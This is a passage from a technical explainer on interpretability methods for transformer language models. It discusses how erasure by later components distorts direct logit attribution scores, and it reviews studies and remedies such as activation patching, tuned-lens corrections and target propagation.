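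A more precise test would take the two quantities from the correlation study, L0H2's DLA score and the score of the erasing heads' V-composition part, and add them for each prompt. A sum close to zero would show that those heads cancel the misleading score on that prompt. If the sum stayed close to L0H2's own score, V-composition would not be cancelling it, and the high score would reflect a fixed preference that reaches the output unless another component removes it.

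## Does erasure occur in other models, and what should analysts do about it?

The evidence so far comes from one head in one four-layer model. Dao et al. suggest looking for erasure in two known circuits, the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and the one Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) described in a small transformer that completes Python docstrings. Studies of both circuits report high DLA scores for early attention heads. Erasure is more likely to distort an early head's score than a late head's, because an early head's output passes through more layers before it reaches the logits. Dao et al. didn't test these scores, and write only that they "would be interesting to investigate".

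### Causal evidence from other models

The clearest evidence of erasure in other models comes from research on self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablation of an earlier one. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on factual prompts and found that later MLP layers partly cancel directions that earlier components wrote, an effect they call MLP erasure. Ablating the earlier component also weakens this cancellation, which accounts for some of the self-repair they saw.

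*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) describes attention heads in GPT-2 small that do something similar. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, these heads attend to that word and lower its logit. Ablating the heads that make the prediction weakens the suppression, so the prediction helps cause it. Unlike the erasure in GELU-4L, this suppression depends on what the model is about to predict.

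Rushing and Nanda looked for erasure by individual neurons on ordinary text. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, then measured how each neuron in the final MLP layer changed its contribution to the correct next token's logit. For head L10H11 of Pythia-160M, they took the 2% of tokens where the final MLP layer most offset the drop in that logit, and picked the neuron that offset it most on each token. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. This counts as erasure because the neuron's opposition depended on the head's output. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the logit, so a single DLA score for the layer would have hidden the erasing neuron.

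A few neurons often account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest neuron offset at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. GPT-2 small and two Pythia models showed the same concentration. However, different neurons erase on different texts. For L10H11, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. These experiments used tokens where the head's direct effect or the self-repair was unusually large, so they show that erasure happens in these models but not how common it is.

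They also measure only cancellation along the logit-difference direction, which is narrower than what the projection ratio measures. Take the writing head from the earlier two-dimensional example, which outputs (2, 0) and has a DLA score of 1.00 along d = (0.5, 0.2). If a later neuron responds by writing (0, −5), it scores −1.00 and fully cancels the head's effect on the logit difference. But (0, −5) is at right angles to the head's output, so the projection ratio stays at 1 and the neuron has freed no space in the residual stream. DLA is equally misleading whether a later component erases the head's output or only cancels its effect on the logit difference. The neuron results therefore support the warning about DLA better than they support the memory management hypothesis.

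### Opposition without a causal link

Two later studies cover many more models, but neither tests whether one component cancels another because of what the other wrote.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined the weights of 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. These models use gated MLP neurons, which have two input weight vectors instead of one. For an input x, such a neuron adds

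Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

to the residual stream. Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for most negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. If w_out points the opposite way from w_in and the Swish term is positive, the neuron reduces whatever it detects along w_in. In all 12 models, the median cosine similarity between w_in and w_out is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

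This evidence resembles the weight-based evidence that Elhage and colleagues gave in 2021 and has the same limits. A neuron's output vector is also almost never exactly opposite to the direction the neuron detects. If the cosine between them is −0.5, only a quarter of the output's squared length lies along that direction.

The same neuron can also add to the direction instead of reducing it, because Swish dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B whose weights suggest that it removes the direction for "again", but it strengthened that direction in some contexts where "again" was a plausible next word. They planned ablation experiments to find out what such neurons contribute. The pattern across layers may not apply to GELU-4L, because GELU-4L follows the design of GPT-2, whose neurons have no gate. Gerstner and Schütze note that in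 GPT-2, neurons of this kind appear mostly in the earlier layers.

*Through the Looking Glass* measures how much components oppose each other as a model runs. It divides the predicted token's logit into contributions from single MLP neurons and single attention channels (a channel is one dimension of a head's value vector), then adds up the positive and negative contributions separately. Across 18 models, the negative contributions total a median of seven times the net. At that ratio, a net contribution of 10 logits would consist of +80 and −70.

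These totals don't show which components oppose each other, or why. Components that had no effect on one another would still produce large positive and negative totals if each pushed a given token's logit slightly up or down. Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppress the runner-up token, and found that the contributions against it were no different from those against any other token. He attributes most of the opposition to the model moving and organising information in the stream. In his main model, a fixed linear map of the state entering a layer accounts for 74% of what the layer adds, and a rotation alone accounts for 63%. Such a rotation can look like erasure because it lowers an early output's projection ratio without removing the information from the stream.

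Another of Oskin's results looks closer to the L0H2 case. He edited models to write new vectors at various depths. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one written in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. He attributes the loss to the two lowest layers, which erase the input token's representation and store it in other directions. This is evidence that early outputs can fade quickly in a deeper model. But he inserted these vectors, in models he had trained for the paper, so the result doesn't show that later components erase what a trained head normally writes.

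### Varying the prompts

Dao and colleagues give analysts two recommendations. The first is to test effects on varied prompts, especially prompts with different correct answers.

This would quickly reveal a fixed preference in L0H2. Suppose it favours " bottom" by 0.5 logits both on the cupboard prompt and on a version that names the bottom first. Its scores for the correct answer are then 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. A head that identifies the missing word would score positively on both prompts.

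The same arithmetic limits what the early heads in the IOI circuit could be doing. If a set of prompts uses each name equally often as the right and the wrong answer, a head that writes the same vector on every prompt has an average score of zero. An early head with a high average on such prompts must therefore write something that depends on the names. Later components might still erase that output, but this would be harder than removing the nearly constant vector that L0H2 seems to write, because the output changes with the names.

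Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, provide some evidence on early components in this circuit. Their method starts from each component's DLA score and passes that credit back to the earlier components that fed it. They ran it on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and on matched prompts where no name repeats, so the task is absent. They compared how often each component appeared among the inputs to three known connections in the circuit. Without the task, the components that path patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often. Layer-0 components appeared about as often with or without the task, and Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term.

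L0H2's score is also insensitive to the text. But Chen and colleagues measured how often components feed into later heads. They did not measure whether anything removes those components' output, and a bias that reached the logits intact would give the same result. The early-head scores in the IOI and docstring circuits therefore remain unexplained.

Averaging has a drawback too, because it hides fixed preferences that do reach the output along with those that later heads erase. An analyst should therefore look at the scores for each correct answer separately before averaging them. Some tasks also have no natural matched prompt. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, and they couldn't separate bias from signal.

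### Adding activation patching

The second recommendation is to combine DLA with activation patching. The direct and indirect effects of an erased output should roughly cancel, so a head with a high DLA score but a small total effect is worth examining further.

The result depends on what the analyst replaces the head's output with. For a head like L0H2, substituting its average output or its output on another text would be no better than the input swap on the four prompts, which can't detect erasure.

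Zero ablation, which replaces L0H2's output with zeros, could detect the erasure. But Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it because it changes the size of the residual stream more than other ablations do and produces activations the model never learned to handle. They also suggest freezing the final normalisation during the ablation, or using path patching. For L0H2, zero ablation with the normalisation frozen seems a reasonable compromise. An analyst who already suspects particular heads of erasing the output can instead subtract it from those heads' value inputs alone, as Dao et al. did.

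Oskin cites and follows their recommendation, using DLA to rank components and then removing them to see whether the prediction changes. He measures the effect by the gap between the predicted token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, because a removal can shift all the logits together. In GPT-2, removal moved this gap and the predicted token's raw logit in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases.

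### Telling erasure from a backup

A small total effect can have more than one cause. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. In their example of erasure, a later component responds to a contribution of x by adding −0.7x. The formula then gives −0.3x + x = 0.7x of self-repair, which they call "anti-erasure", although no other component has taken over the ablated one's work.

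A backup component could produce the same numbers. Setting x to 1 gives:

| Case | Later component's DLA score in the intact run | Its score after the ablation | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Backup | 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The later component's DLA scores can distinguish erasure from backup, which the total effect can't. An erasing component has a negative score that moves toward zero when the early output is removed, while a backup's score rises from near zero. Analysts should therefore score the later components with and without the ablation, not only the component they ablate. Some of the apparent repair may involve neither mechanism. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that the change in the final normalisation alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers.

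A component with a small total effect may still matter, since other components may use its output before later heads erase it. Patching on one prompt measures only the effect on one choice between tokens, so it can miss effects on other predictions. An analyst who wants to rule a head out altogether should also check whether ablating it makes the model's predictions worse on ordinary text.

### Correcting the score with a learned lens

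Because patching is slow, some researchers have tried to correct the DLA score itself. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use a form of DLA to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the relevant passage doesn't contain the answer word for word. They list three sources of error in scoring a head by its direct path to the logits:

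1. **Normalisation:** the final normalisation rescales every output. This changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of heads at a given step.
2. **Later attention heads:** these can amplify or cancel the output, so the score may be the wrong size or even have the wrong sign.
3. **Later MLPs:** these transform the output in non-linear ways, so a head may help the answer only after an MLP has processed what it wrote.

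Erasure like that found in GELU-4L falls under the second of these errors. Gema and colleagues argue that a learned linear lens could in principle correct the first two errors but not the third. They use the tuned lens, which learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer so that A · x + b, passed through the unembedding, approximates the model's final predictions. The corrected score for an output c is u · A · c instead of u · c, where u is the answer token's unembedding vector. This would still not correct for erasure by MLP neurons, as in Pythia-160M, to the extent that the erasure is non-linear.

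The lens might also fail on L0H2, even though attention heads erase its output. If the head writes nearly the same vector w on every text, training constrains only the sum A · w + b. The lens could then account for the erasure by adjusting b instead of shrinking A · w. Since the corrected score uses only A · w, it would still be too high. A lens should work better on erased outputs that vary from text to text.

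Gema and colleagues got mixed results when they tried the lens on Gemma-3-27B. It gave high scores to two heads in layer 11 that the uncorrected score had missed, but most high-scoring heads were still in the later layers. They also ablated the top-ranked heads under each score to see which set mattered more for retrieval. The corrected ranking did better when they ablated many heads, but the uncorrected one did better with only a few.

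Gema and colleagues' most relevant result for erasure comes from Gemma-3-12B, where several layer-0 heads scored highly but activation patching didn't pick them out. They suggest that later components may cancel or transform what these heads write, or that other heads may make up for the loss of any single one, but they couldn't decide between the two explanations. Comparing later components' scores before and after ablating a head could help distinguish them. These heads probably aren't simple copies of L0H2, though, because the scoring method subtracts what a head contributes from outside the relevant passage, which should remove most of a contribution that is the same at every position.

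### Following later components backwards

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) argue that DLA works poorly in early layers because it ignores what later layers do with an output. Their method carries the answer token's unembedding vector backwards through the model, adjusting it at each layer for how later components use the residual stream. The dot product of a component's output with the adjusted vector then includes an estimate of that component's indirect effect. One backward pass covers every component.

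In the two-dimensional example, adding the erasing head's response (−0.90) to the writing head's direct score (1.00) would give the true effect of 0.10. The method adds only part of that response. To keep the calculation stable, it gives a weight of 0.5 to influence through a head's values and divides the rest between queries and keys. If the erasing head's attention pattern doesn't depend on the writing head, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.55. This is better than DLA's score but still more than five times the true effect.

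Jantsch and colleagues checked the method against activation patching on 200 IOI prompts, scoring all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise. The method is also much faster on long texts, taking 129 seconds on a reading-comprehension dataset where activation patching took 5,371. This makes it practical for a first pass over a large model, and analysts can then reserve patching for heads that look important or whose DLA scores differ sharply from the method's estimates.
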